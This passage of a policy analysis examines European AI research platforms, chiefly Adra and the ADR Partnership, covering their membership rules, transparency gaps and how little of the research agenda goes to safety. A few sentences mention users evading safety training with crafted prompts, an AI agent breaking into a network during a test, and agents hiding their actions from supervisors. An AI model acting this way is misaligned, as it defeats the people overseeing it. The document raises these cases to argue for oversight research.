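- Recorded dissent exists, but only for directors. Under Adra's *Internal Regulations* (2025), one-sixth of the board can raise a "Formal Concern" before a vote, which goes into the minutes and postpones the motion to a later meeting. On a board of 18 that takes three directors, none of whom an NGO can propose or elect.

#### Frontier developers and safety organisations

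Adra's governing documents do not name individual companies or break the membership down by type, so it is unclear whether any frontier developer or AI safety organisation belongs to it. The documents do establish what such members could do. The FAQs direct readers to a member list on the association's website, which is the starting point for judging what Adra can know about advanced AI.

An American developer could join Adra and vote. Voting members must have regular activities in Europe, and Adra presumes that a company with a branch office there has them. The 2021 fee table counts only employees in Europe, so a developer with 200 employees there would apparently have paid €2,000, the rate for a small firm. Getting onto the board would be harder, because the 2025 regulations added a requirement that directors come from organisations headquartered in the EU or in a country associated with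 its research programme. It is unclear from the rule whether a developer's European subsidiary would qualify.

This combination suits a body that wants European control of its agenda, though it does little for oversight. A developer that joins has to contribute to at least one topic group but decides what its experts disclose there, so a platform that wanted to know about a dangerous capability would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

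An AI safety organisation's rights would depend on its legal status. A university's safety laboratory could join as a research member, vote and propose a candidate for the board, but a campaigning NGO would have no vote. Adra classes independent research groups without ties to an existing member as industry, so a non-profit laboratory that tests AI models might vote alongside the companies whose models it tests.

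Such an organisation should also read the purpose set out in the statutes, which includes fostering "a positive perception" of AI, data and robotics. The general assembly can expel a member, by a two-thirds majority, for acting against that purpose or seriously harming the members' interests. A group that plans to publish unflattering test results would be wise to ask for a written assurance before it joins, even though Adra may never use this clause against a critic.

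### Where a regulator should sit

The aviation council had regulators among its members. This arrangement lets regulators hear early about technologies they will have to assess and tell researchers what evidence they will want. If a regulator explains in 2026 how it intends to test a medical robot, companies and universities can develop the measurement methods before the robot is ready for sale.

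Full membership of a body like Adra would put a regulator in an awkward position. Adra admits government agencies with a demonstrable interest in "supporting the development" of European AI, but a regulator may have to keep an AI product off the market. Every applicant must also agree to follow the decisions of the association's governing bodies.

The confidentiality rules are a bigger problem. Members may use confidential information from other members only for the association's purposes, and may disclose it only if the other members consent or the law requires it. An official might hear in a topic group that a company's warehouse robot sometimes fails to detect people. Unless a law obliges the official to act, opening an investigation because of that remark could break the association's rules. A regulator that never attended would avoid this problem, but it would also miss the technical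 discussion and leave companies' complaints about regulation unanswered.

Observer status is the best of the three options for a body of this kind. Adra could offer it without changing its statutes, because its president can invite outsiders to board meetings as non-voting advisers. The 2025 regulations also let European countries send observers, and the ADR memorandum lets regulators observe the partnership board.

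If the regulator is invited, it should publish which meetings it attends and be able to have its disagreement recorded, as BEUC asked for civil society. It should send technical staff who do not investigate the members. Above all, it should agree in writing that it may use anything it hears to enforce the law.

Companies will speak less openly in front of an observer with that freedom. This is acceptable if the regulator has its own legal right to demand the information. A regulator without that right would still depend on what companies volunteer, even if it attended the meetings.

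## Writing rules on openness and transparency

The European Commission distinguishes between a platform's openness and its transparency. In a 2006 paper that Moodie quotes, it defined openness as the degree to which a platform "encourages and allows the participation of a broad range of stakeholders". Transparency covers the steps a platform takes to communicate openly with its audiences, including the general public, and to give them full and up-to-date information about its activities. Regulators and consumer groups can take part only if the platform's rules let them in, and everyone else needs to know what the platform does in order to judge it.

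Founders need rules for both, because a body can easily have one without the other.

### An open committee with closed papers

JTC 21, the committee that drafts technical standards for the EU's AI Act, is fairly open but not very transparent. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in 2021. Once the Commission has approved a standard, the law presumes that companies selling high-risk AI systems in Europe comply with the matching requirements of the Act if they follow that standard.

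In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that organisations representing consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small firms all follow the committee's work. The small firms' organisation chairs the working group that hosts the standard on risk management. The EU funds these organisations. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards in all fields, whereas an NGO that joins Adra pays a fee.

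Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies that cooperate in the work. The committee's papers are on a password-protected website, and its list of members does not show who employs them. Participants also promise that, when they use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, they will not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent.

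The secrecy makes it hard to check how open the committee is. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission pointed to the results of a questionnaire the committee launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But those results are on the committee's own platform, and without knowing affiliations an outsider cannot tell whether an "independent" expert is a consultant with a large AI company as a client. A headcount also doesn't show how much each expert writes.

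A research body can also be transparent without being open. Five chief executives could stream their meetings and publish every draft of a research agenda while admitting nobody else to the group. The public would know how they chose their priorities but could not change them.

### The voluntary code and the 2013 criteria

On 15 December 2004, Janez Potočnik, the research commissioner, warned the leaders of the 22 platforms then operating that platforms "will founder if allowed to drift into 'closed shops'". According to CORDIS's *Potocnik calls on Technology Platforms to commit to openness*, he wanted clear rules of access for existing and new stakeholders, and invited the leaders to work towards a voluntary code of good practice. He also said that the Commission did not want to hinder the platforms' independence, which may be why the code was voluntary.

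The industrial leaders agreed that day to work towards one, according to a European Commission memo. By June 2005 they had signed up to it, as the European Commission's *Report on European Technology Platforms and Joint Technology Initiatives* (2005) records. The Commission's accounts give the code's broad duties:

- to be open to all relevant stakeholders, including small and medium-sized firms and groups that represent wider interests in society
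- to have rules on participation
- to communicate with the platform's own constituency
- to hold a dialogue with other parts of society.

Neither account mentions a deadline for publishing minutes, a right of appeal for rejected applicants, or a penalty. The signatories were also the industrial leaders, who had the least to lose from loose rules. Platforms have continued to write their own codes, including the *Code of Conduct* of the Waterborne Technology Platform for shipping and the *Compliance Code of Conduct* of ERTRAC, the road transport platform.

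The Commission had its own conditions for recognising a platform. Around 2007 these included representation from a wide range of stakeholders but not transparency, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The European Commission's 2013 strategy added transparency. To gain recognition under its six criteria, a platform had to:

1. serve the EU's growth strategy, by addressing a major social challenge or building up industry in an important field
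2. cover a sizeable part of a current or future market
3. work in a field where the EU has the skills and capacity to develop the technology and profit from it
4. represent its field, be transparent in its activities and be open to new members
5. reach beyond a niche without duplicating other platforms' work
6. have committed support from industry and member states, and be able to deliver its agenda.

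A platform that failed the criteria could lose its recognition, a consequence the code lacked. But only one of the six criteria concerned openness and transparency, and the strategy did not specify which documents a platform had to publish. The Commission was to develop the practical details in an internal guidance note, in discussion with the platforms it would be judging.

### Did the code keep platforms open?

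In the 2008 evaluation, members rated their platforms' openness and transparency on a four-point scale, and Moodie concludes from the results that members were satisfied. Overall satisfaction was 3.5 out of 5, according to CORDIS. Like the survey's other results, these ratings came only from people who already belonged to the platforms.

In interviews Moodie conducted in 2008, people involved in the platforms openly acknowledged that some platforms had refused groups because they offered little "added value" to what the platform already had. Moodie cites only three interviews for this, too few to calculate a refusal rate, and the evaluators made little attempt to find out whether any groups had trouble joining. Still, insiders had little reason to invent an admission that made their platforms look bad.

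Platforms have some reason to test what applicants can contribute, because research agendas are technical documents and every additional member makes meetings longer. A platform with 40 robot makers may well need a battery specialist more than another robot maker.

The problem is that existing members decide what counts as value. An organisation that wants a technology to develop more slowly, or wants more of the money to go to testing, may look useless to companies that want larger grants for building it. According to Moodie, the Commission held that any group that believed it could contribute had a right of access. A platform breaks that principle if it turns groups away because its members see no value in them.

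A rejected group also missed opportunities that its competitors inside the platform had. Members told Moodie that they had joined to influence the EU research programme, meet project partners and receive more funding.

Between 2008 and 2010, when the code was at least three years old, evaluators noted a risk that large firms would capture the platforms, which also counts against the code. This risk does not prove that large firms captured any particular platform, and Moodie is more optimistic. He argues that industry leaders knew a one-sided agenda would attract criticism, that companies disagree about research priorities as much as academics do, and that publicity discourages any one group from taking over.

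Those safeguards work best when companies want different things. One AI company may want research on robots and another on chips, but both may prefer light testing requirements. When companies share an interest like that, their rivalry does not protect the public, and publishing the draft helps only if someone outside reads it in time to object.

A platform that keeps an expertise test can make it harder to abuse by publishing it in advance, giving each rejected applicant written reasons, and reporting every year how many organisations applied and how many it refused. A non-member should hear appeals. These measures cost little, and the yearly figures would supply the evidence that the 2008 evaluators failed to collect.

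### The rules that apply today

#### Duties of partnerships

European partnerships have to demonstrate openness and transparency from the start. According to ERA-LEARN, founders preparing a partnership should invite a broad range of partners from the relevant sectors and regions and make the procedures for joining available.

In the memorandum that Adra and the European Commission signed for the ADR Partnership, Adra's side agrees to publish information on how the partnership works, including who sits on its bodies and what the partnership board decides. It must also consult members and other relevant stakeholders openly on priorities and keep an open policy on membership. As far as possible, non-members should be able to join the extra activities that Adra's members count towards their contribution.

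Nobody can enforce these duties in court, but the Commission's evaluations have to examine openness and transparency and take account of stakeholders' views.

#### Conflicts of interest

The memorandum is weaker on conflicts of interest. The partnership board "may" adopt rules of procedure that cover them, based on a model from the Commission, but it does not have to.

These conflicts are part of the design, because a company's expert can recommend a research topic on warehouse robots and the company can then apply for the grant. Excluding everyone with such an interest would leave few people who know the field. A workable rule would require experts to declare which topics their employers expect to bid for, and would keep them out of the final decision when a topic seems to suit only one bidder.

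The Commission has stricter rules for the expert groups it sets up itself. According to a reply published by the European Ombudsman, a public register lists the members and tasks of these groups and their sub-groups, and the Commission's central secretariat checks that departments publish the terms of reference and calls for applications. Experts whom the Commission appoints in a personal capacity must also declare their interests. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted similar rules for JTC 21, including a requirement that consultants name the clients they represent.

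#### The EU Transparency Register

Organisations that try to influence EU policy can sign up to the public EU Transparency Register. Under its guidelines, the EU institutions reserve some kinds of access for registered organisations. According to the register's *EU Transparency code of conduct*, organisations must follow a code of conduct to stay registered.

According to Transparency International EU's *List of publicly available information on EU grants for NGO* (2025), an entry lists the interests an organisation represents, the EU policies it targets, the EU-supported forums and platforms it takes part in, and its meetings with the Commission. The organisation reports most of this information itself.

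The register entries of a platform's members may be more useful than the platform's own entry. If an AI developer belongs to a platform and also meets the Commission separately about the same policy, a reader can compare the two and ask what the separate meetings are for. The register will not show what the developer said inside the platform.

#### Public access to documents

The European Union's *Access to information, transparency* states that the EU has a general duty to disclose information on policy-making and spending. A 2001 regulation puts this duty into practice by letting people request documents held by the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission. Joint undertakings are EU bodies, so the public can request their documents under the same rules.

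A private association like Adra has no such general duty. Outsiders can still ask the Commission for papers the association has sent it, but this works only if the Commission holds them, as the JTC 21 case shows.

In May 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. In August the responsible department replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act could log in to the committee's folders, according to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, but CEN and CENELEC held the documents. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the Commission to review the August reply.

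The Commission also argued that it would have to refuse access to preparatory papers because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, the type JTC 21 is drafting, because they form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as covering a standard only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. On that reading, drafts and minutes would stay closed while outsiders could still influence the text, although anyone can comment on the draft standard during a public consultation.

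The European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration in the inquiry, in an outcome dated 25 November 2026. Campaigners therefore cannot rely on the Ombudsman to secure access to a private body's documents, even when that body is writing rules with legal effects.

Founders can avoid the problem by adding one sentence to the statutes that requires the secretariat to send the Commission all agendas, minutes and attendance lists, with each attendee's employer named. The Commission would then hold the documents and have to consider requests for them, though it could still apply the legal exceptions.

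### A disclosure check on Adra

The check covers six things an outsider would want to see: members, minutes, votes, funding, dissent and draft agendas. The table shows what is public or has to be, mainly under the memorandum and Adra's own rules. Adra may publish more than these require, so its website is worth checking before concluding that a document is secret.

| Item | Public, or due to be? | What can stay hidden |
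|---|---|---|
| Members | Yes. Adra's website has a list, and the partnership has to publish who sits on its bodies | Which members do most of the drafting |
| Minutes | Partly. The partnership has to publish its board's decisions | The discussion behind them, and the minutes of Adra's own board |
| Votes | No duty under the memorandum. The partnership board works by agreement | How Adra's directors voted |
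| Funding | Partly. Adra has published its fee scale, and the Commission publishes who receives its grants | Each company's own contribution, because the records may be anonymous |
| Dissent | No duty under the memorandum. Directors' formal concerns go into Adra's minutes | Who objected, and why |
| Draft agendas | Partly. Adra has to consult openly on priorities | The drafts themselves, and the comments on them |

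Only the membership list passes with few caveats. The gaps in disclosure of dissent and draft agendas matter most to anyone worried about capture. Suppose a draft agenda includes research on independent testing of advanced AI models, and the final version leaves it out. If the draft and comments are public, a journalist can find out who asked for the change. Otherwise, the final version looks as if everyone agreed to it.

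The partnership board's minutes may be available on request even if nobody publishes them. A Commission official co-chairs the board, so the Commission probably holds its papers and would have to consider a request for them. Adra's internal minutes are harder to get. Commission staff may attend some of Adra's meetings as observers, and their own notes would be Commission documents, but the access rules would cover Adra's minutes only if Adra had sent them to the Commission.

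When a platform publishes everything, people speak less freely because their words may appear in a newspaper, and the real discussion may move to private calls that leave no record. CEN and CENELEC's rule against naming participants is meant to protect frank discussion, but it also hides the participants' employers. A platform can avoid this by recording positions under the organisation's name without attributing remarks to individuals.

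A new AI platform could reasonably commit to publishing its decisions, how each organisation voted and any written dissent within 30 days of a meeting. It could also put each draft agenda online for six weeks and publish the comments with the final version. Small organisations would benefit most from the six weeks, because they need time to consult their own experts.

### What to keep restricted, and from whom

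A platform could pass all six parts of this check and still give the public no information about AI models. Its minutes record its own business, and if its members never tell it what their models can do, it has nothing to publish on the subject.

If developers do start to share safety information, the platform should not publish all of it. Three kinds need different treatment:

- Security flaws. Describing an unrepaired flaw in a widely used AI agent would help attackers. Most of the details can become public after the repair, when other developers can learn from them.
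- Dangerous capabilities. If a test finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the public should learn that the model failed and what its developer did about it. The questions and answers from the test should stay restricted, perhaps permanently, because repairing the model does not make the instructions harmless.
- Trade secrets. Publishing a company's training methods could wipe out much of its investment without making anybody safer. Competition law also limits what rival companies may tell each other. But a company can be tempted to label an embarrassing test result a trade secret.

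Tiered access deals with this by giving different groups different amounts of detail. Take the earlier example of an AI agent that breaks into another company's network during a test:

| Who | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The public | That the incident happened, when, what harm it did, and whether the developer has fixed the cause |
| Platform members and vetted researchers | How the test setup failed and how to prevent a repeat |
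| The regulator and the company that was broken into | The full logs, the flaw and the names of those involved |

The JTC 21 inquiry included a simple version of this arrangement. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* records that the Commission let the Ombudsman inspect documents, including some the Commission had obtained from the standards organisations. An independent official could check the Commission's account against papers that the public had not seen.

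The developer can propose which tier applies and give reasons, but an independent officer should decide. Each restriction should have a review date. The platform should also keep a public log of what it is withholding, by type and reason. Without this log, outsiders cannot object to the secrecy because they do not know that the information exists.

Vetting could also bring back the problem of the "added value" test. If only technical experts from companies and large laboratories qualify for the middle tier, consumer groups will have to rely on summaries written by the organisations they are trying to check. At least one expert chosen by civil society, and paid for the work, should have access to the restricted material. Because every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, only very few people, including that expert, should see the most dangerous test results.

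The platform's legal form determines whether a requester can challenge a decision to withhold a document. If a joint undertaking refuses to release one, the requester can complain to the Ombudsman or go to the EU courts. A private association's refusal is usually final, so its founders would have to set up their own review, for example by appointing an outside reviewer who can read the restricted files and order their release.

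## Setting the research agenda

Members of a platform have the most influence over public money through its research agenda. Even a platform that admits everyone who applies and publishes all its minutes can write an agenda with hardly any safety research in it. Officials can still add a topic missing from the agenda to a call for proposals, but then nobody in the platform is arguing for it.

### Who can add or strike a topic

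The table lists the nine steps a topic goes through, from the platform's first document to a research result. It combines the stages in the European Commission's 2004 report with the procedure in the ADR memorandum.

| Step | Who can add a topic | Who can strike it |
|---|---|---|
| Vision document | The founders, usually senior executives | The founders |
| Working groups | Members who send experts | The other experts in the group |
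| Draft | The editors | The editors |
| Consultation | Anyone who replies can propose one | The editors, who choose which replies to use |
| Published agenda | The association | The association |
| Commission work programme | The Commission, after hearing the association and national officials | The Commission |
| Call for proposals | Nobody, because the work programme has fixed the topics | Nobody |
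| Grant | Applicants, through what they offer to study | Evaluators, if no proposal is good enough |
| Result | The research team, within its grant agreement | The research team, if it drops a line of work |

Most topics that drop out do so without anyone deciding to remove them. If no expert in a working group writes the paragraph on testing, for example, the draft omits the topic, and there is no vote that an outsider could look up.

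Adra's current agenda began with a consultation draft, *Strategic orientations towards an AI, Data, Robotics roadmap 2025-2027* (Adra, 2023), dated May 2023 and released in June. Adra then held a workshop in Brussels on 5 July to discuss gaps and the "big tickets", its name for the main priorities. Heintz, Belbachir and Curry (2023) edited a first version of the full document, the *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027*, dated 6 November. Version 1.3 followed in February 2024 (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2024) and version 2.beta in January 2026 (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2026).

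The main headings were settled early. At least four of the six big tickets were on the workshop's list in July 2023 and remain in 2026 with small changes of wording. Anyone who wanted a seventh big ticket on AI safety would probably have had to ask before that summer. Later contributors could still change the content under each heading.

The 2026 version names three editors, a reference group of ten and 19 contributors, all of whom list a university, research organisation, association or similar body as their affiliation rather than a company. This makes crude capture, such as a company's lobbyist deleting a paragraph, less likely. However, the researchers may want grants from the same calls, and the list of names does not show who wrote which part.

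The editors also thank the Commission for its contributions, so officials helped write advice addressed to the Commission. This early contact saves everyone from working on topics the Commission will never fund, but a topic officials dislike can also be dropped before the public sees a draft.

Members can introduce a new idea most easily through a working group. Adra had 15 topic groups in June 2025, according to its slide presentation *Accelerating European AI, Data, and Robotics sovereignty and competitiveness* (2025). They cover fields such as farming, healthcare, factory automation, standards and generative AI, and none has "safety" in its name. A member who wants research on dangerous capabilities has to raise it in a group on another topic or persuade Adra to start a new one.

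### What Adra's agenda for 2025–2027 asks for

The 91-page agenda covers missions and goals, then trends and gaps, and then the six big tickets, most of which have a roadmap of near-, medium- and long-term objectives. Heintz and colleagues attach no budget to any of the six, so the Commission could fund the work on robots without funding the work on testing.

The table counts topics that have their own heading among each ticket's challenges, limitations or bottlenecks. A topic counts as safety if its main purpose is to keep an AI system from doing harm, protect it from attack, or find out whether it can be trusted.

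| Big ticket | Topics | On safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technological foundations | 3 | 1: security against attack |
| 2. General-purpose AI, data and robotics | 11 | 2: evaluation and auditing; manipulation of users |
| 3. Data and model ecosystems | 4 | 0 |
| 4. Next-generation robots | 11 | 2: safe behaviour in complex surroundings; safety by design |
| 5. Technology for the sciences | 9 | 0 |
| 6. Tools for compliance | 7 | 3: measuring trustworthiness; systems that change after release; security, safety and resilience |
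| Total | 45 | 8 |

Eight out of 45 topics is a reasonable share for an agenda about competitiveness. The count would rise to 12 if it included bias, explainability, transparency and ethics by design. But the eight topics mostly concern products that fail, mislead people or come under attack, and much less of the text is about highly capable systems that people can no longer control.

The second big ticket is general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include most generative AI. The editors exclude artificial general intelligence, which they call "currently beyond reach". That judgement affects the rest of the agenda, because it leaves little reason to plan research on controlling such systems.

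Some of the evidence in this part was out of date within months. The editors cite a score of 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to show that there are still tests models cannot pass. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, as Benjamin Todd recorded in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026). The agenda also describes with approval a scientific challenge to build AI that can make Nobel-quality discoveries "highly autonomously" by 2050. That approval is hard to reconcile with leaving very capable systems out of the plan.

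The editors explain that developers use human feedback to stop models from producing dangerous output, but that users can get round these barriers with carefully worded prompts and more remains to be done. Yet the roadmap for this big ticket sets objectives on data, explanations, factual accuracy, reasoning and running costs, but none on robustness against such prompts. The roadmaps for the first and sixth tickets mention robustness, but mostly as one word in a list of desirable qualities.

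The agenda notes that general-purpose systems may develop new capabilities and risks, and calls for benchmarks, metrics and guidance for evaluating and auditing them. It does not specify which capabilities to test for, who should do the testing or what should happen after a bad result. The second ticket's roadmap does not include evaluation, although the sixth ticket's roadmap includes work on auditing methods.

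The agenda is more concrete about human control. It calls for AI agents that can carry out multi-step industrial tasks "while maintaining human oversight", and the sixth ticket would develop and pilot oversight methods. The editors admit that too little is known about "human oversight at scale", meaning how a few people can supervise many automated decisions. This is one of the agenda's most useful topics for advanced AI, since companies now run agents in large teams.

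**Loss of control.** One sentence in the sixth ticket calls for research on systemic risk, "including cybersecurity capabilities and loss of control". The roadmap repeats the aim of preventing systemic risks but lists no methods. An official who wants to fund the subject can cite the ticket, but a research team would still have to work out what to study.

The editors discuss the safety of robots more fully than the safety of models. They suggest building robots from soft, light materials so that a collision does little damage, and they expect such robots to be easier to certify. For decades, robot makers have had to prove to customers and inspectors that their machines will not hurt anyone, which may be why the engineers had concrete proposals ready.

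### One topic's journey, 2020 to 2024

Robustness is also a good topic to trace from an agenda to a project, because the route is fairly well documented:

- **September 2020:** the associations that later founded Adra publish the previous agenda.
- **2021:** the EU's first Horizon Europe work programme, for 2021 and 2022, includes a call on "verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency" for trustworthy AI. Heintz and colleagues describe the programme as aligned with the 2020 agenda.
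- **17 October 2022:** nine projects funded under the call present themselves at a launch event, as Villar, Linden and Piatkiewicz (2025), in *Support to partnership projects*, report. They include SAFEXPLAIN, TUPLES and REXASI-PRO.
- **29 May 2024:** an online workshop brings together work on robustness and transparency.

The projects were presented 25 months after the agenda, and the workshop took place 19 months after that. Villar and colleagues list the nine projects without their budgets, so anyone who wants to know what the topic cost has to add up the grants in the Commission's records.

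The agenda and the call are also less closely linked than the dates suggest. The two documents agree, but the Commission might have funded robustness without the agenda. The call also combined robustness with energy efficiency, so a team could win a grant mainly for making AI use less electricity. Another 29 projects presented at the same event came from calls on bias, the environment, work and robotics. The projects at the second launch event, in February 2024, came from 14 calls. Two of the calls had "trustworthy" in their titles and none had "safety" or "robustness", although titles are only a rough guide to what a project studies.

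AI developers move much faster. On 7 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. By 17 November, it had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. A developer that releases a new model every three months will release eight in the 25 months between an agenda and the first presentation of the projects.

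The field changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, just after the nine projects had introduced themselves. According to the 2026 agenda, the previous decade's research on trustworthy AI dealt with systems that make predictions, and its results "do not apply to GenAI". This is probably too sweeping, since some testing methods work for both kinds of system. But if it is even partly right, some of the robustness research was aimed at the wrong systems before it had properly begun.

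The editors, whose update came out a year into the period it covers, acknowledge the delay. They say it is difficult to prepare for a work programme that starts in two years, and they blame part of Europe's weakness in AI on funding cycles that do not keep pace with the technology.

A slow agenda can still be useful for questions that outlast any one model, such as how to prove that a system stays within set limits, how to measure whether a human supervisor notices mistakes, and how to keep a safety certificate valid when a system changes after release. It is poorly suited to commissioning tests of a particular model, because the model will be obsolete before the grant agreement is signed. Such urgent work needs a standing team that already has funding, or a fund that can open a call within weeks. An agenda can stay relevant longer if it describes the problem and leaves the technique to the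 applicants. A topic worded as "detect when an AI agent exceeds its instructions" would have held up better after ChatGPT's release than one that named a type of model.

### Epidemic preparedness before COVID-19

The most serious criticism of an industry-written agenda concerns the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a drug research programme that grew out of the medicines platform of 2004. The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), a trade body whose members include Pfizer, Novartis and GSK, was the Commission's main partner and drew up the strategic research agenda. IMI became a joint undertaking and ran in two phases from 2008 to 2020. Part of its purpose was to fund research that the market neglects.

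In May 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, two campaign groups criticised industry's influence on IMI and a second partnership, on bio-based industries. Corporate Europe Observatory's *New reports* (2020), which announced work by that group and Global Health Advocates, accused industry lobby groups of having "prevented these partnerships from meaningfully investing" in societal challenges such as epidemic preparedness. In the campaign groups' view, the lobby groups had mostly made the partnerships fund industry's own profitable projects instead.

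The longer report on IMI, Corporate Europe Observatory's *More private than public* (2020), draws on requests for Commission documents, interviews with participants in IMI projects, and IMI's project descriptions. It compares the projects with a list of 25 priority areas that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2013. WHO drew up the list for the Commission to guide EU health research, including IMI's. Searches of the descriptions found no projects on several areas, such as hearing loss and newborn health, and almost nothing on malaria.

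The researchers also found that EFPIA had told companies that in some cases IMI projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". This suggests that companies had brought existing plans into the agenda. That is a good reason for a company to join, but it weakens the claim that IMI was filling gaps left by the market.

The comparison with the WHO list has weaknesses. The researchers searched for exact terms, so ischaemic heart disease scored zero even though IMI had three projects on cardiovascular disease. Many of the 25 areas, such as back pain and alcohol use, have nothing to do with epidemics. IMI did fund work on outbreaks. The report itself lists several Ebola projects, which it describes as "very little, very late", and ZAPI, a project on infectious diseases that pass from animals to people.

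A list of projects can show that a field was neglected, but not that companies refused a proposal to study it. Showing refusal requires minutes or letters that record both the proposal and the companies' decision to decline it. Corporate Europe Observatory calls IMI's decision-making a "black box", which makes it harder to establish whether the companies refused proposals or not.

EFPIA responded on 25 May 2020, calling the report a biased misrepresentation, according to The Pharma Letter's *EFPIA slams Corporate Europe Observatory report on the Innovative Medicines Initiative* (2020). EFPIA pointed to more than 100 projects, which had brought together companies, academics, regulators and patients and had identified 69 new drug targets, 35 of them validated. These figures are reasonable evidence that IMI achieved something, but they have little bearing on preparedness, because a programme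 can find drug targets without preparing for the next epidemic.

IMI defended its work partly with testimonials on its website, including one in which GSK said a project would "definitely not" have been possible without IMI. That may well be true of that project, but companies were unlikely to supply testimonials about projects they had not wanted.

IMI funded "pre-competitive" research, meaning work that rival companies are willing to share. Its director also told the campaigners that this category could not be defined because it changes over time. In practice, then, a topic qualified if enough companies wanted to work on it together. A vaccine for a disease that might never spread has few customers until the disease spreads, so it could fail this test and drop off the agenda unnoticed, without anyone voting against it.

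The evidence described here better supports the claim that companies neglect some research topics than the claim that they refuse to allow them. Either way, the public goes without the research, but the difference matters to the founders of a new platform because a rule against vetoes would prevent refusals without helping topics that no company proposes.

### Why companies might avoid safety research, and why they might want it

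Much of the benefit of AI safety research, like that of vaccines for future epidemics, goes to people who did not pay for it. Suppose a test for dangerous behaviour costs €5 million to develop and would save each of ten AI companies €1 million. The test is worth developing because it would save them €10 million in total, but no single company would pay for it. Public money can solve that problem. But a company that can get only one topic onto the agenda will still prefer research worth €3 million to itself alone, and if all ten companies think this way, nobody proposes the test.

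Safety research can also produce unwelcome results. Research on dangerous capabilities may show that a finished product should not go on sale, whereas failed research on faster chips only wastes some money. A company that has promised investors a release in March has little reason to ask for a study that could delay it until June. Regulators and people suing the company can use the results once they are public.

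Still, companies do ask for some safety research. They have several reasons:

- **Trust.** Hospitals and factories will not buy systems they consider unreliable. Adra's agenda warns that a lack of public acceptance will slow the uptake of AI.
- **Liability.** A company that may have to pay for damage wants to find faults before its customers do. This works less well if a written record of a known fault would make its position in court worse.
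- **Common tools.** If every company has to run similar tests to comply with the AI Act, sharing the cost of developing them saves money. The agenda expects its research on compliance to cut the costs of audits and bring products to market sooner.
- **Early warning.** IMI worked on the problem of medicines that turn out to be harmful or useless only after years of expensive development. An AI company would likewise rather discover that a training method is unsafe before spending a fortune on it.

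All four reasons favour research that helps a company sell a safer product. They are much weaker when the likely conclusion is that nobody should build the product yet, or when the harm would fall on people who are not customers and cannot sue. Adra's agenda largely fits this pattern, as it has detailed plans for certification and compliance but only one sentence on loss of control. This does not prove that companies shaped the text, because the editors' view that general intelligence is out of reach would have produced much the same result.

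### Protecting topics that nobody in the room wants

#### A reserved share of the budget

The Commission could set aside part of a partnership's money for safety research. For the ADR Partnership, with up to €1.3 billion of public funds, a 10% share would have been up to €130 million. Safety research would then no longer have to compete with robots and chips for a place in each work programme.

The weak point is the definition of what counts. The 2021 call put robustness in the same topic as energy efficiency, and applicants will describe almost anything as trustworthy if it helps them get funding. A stricter rule would count only projects whose main result is a test, a safeguard or evidence about a risk, and would let outside reviewers decide which ones qualify. Money left over in a year with too few good proposals should carry over to the next year's safety calls. Otherwise, the partnership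 would benefit from attracting poor proposals.

One drawback of a reserve is that companies may treat safety as dealt with and ignore it in the other 90% of projects, where engineers are building the actual systems. The rules for ordinary grants would therefore still need to require basic testing.

#### Independent topic-setting

A small panel could choose the topics for the reserved money. Its members should not be planning to apply for the grants. Researchers from outside Europe could fill some of the seats, and Europeans could serve if they agreed not to apply for grants for two years.

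The panel needs the power to put a topic on the agenda without the association's consent. IMI had a scientific committee, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory it did little to correct the industry's dominance. Similarly, IMI could ignore most of the WHO list without explaining why, even though the list came from a respected body and the Commission had paid for it.

Independent experts can also choose topics badly. They may favour elegant problems that have little to do with how companies build AI, or design tests that cannot run without access to a company's models. Companies should be able to comment on each topic and point out practical problems, but the panel should make the final choice.

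#### Published reasons for rejection

The cheapest remedy is a public register of proposed topics. Each entry would show who proposed the topic and when, what happened to it, and why. An entry might read: "Tests for AI agents that hide their actions from supervisors. Proposed by a university, March 2027. Left out because a national programme already funds it." Anyone could then check whether the programme exists.

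If IMI had kept such a register, the 2020 argument could have started from an agreed record of whether anyone had proposed work on epidemic preparedness and how the companies had replied.

A register cannot record a topic that nobody proposes. The platform should therefore accept proposals from non-members, and it should have to respond to every item on a list of AI risks drawn up by an independent body. It could turn down most of them, as long as it gave a reason for each.

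Adra could start a register with its next agenda without asking the Commission or changing the memorandum. The other two remedies need the Commission's agreement. The best time to ask for them is before the terms of the ADR Partnership's successor are final.

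## Measuring what the public money bought

Money reserved for safety research pays for studies but may not make AI systems safer. The EU judges its research partnerships mainly by how much money their partners add. The regulation behind Horizon Europe, its current research programme, requires a "strong leverage effect on a sufficient scale", according to the European Commission's interim evaluation of the programme.

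### What leverage counts

Leverage is the private money counted for each euro of public money. Additionality is the part of an investment that nobody would have made without the public money or the partnership. Private money comes in two forms. In direct co-financing, companies pay part of the cost of a project that has an EU grant. In indirect co-financing, they pay for their own projects, which the partnership counts because they follow from its research agenda.

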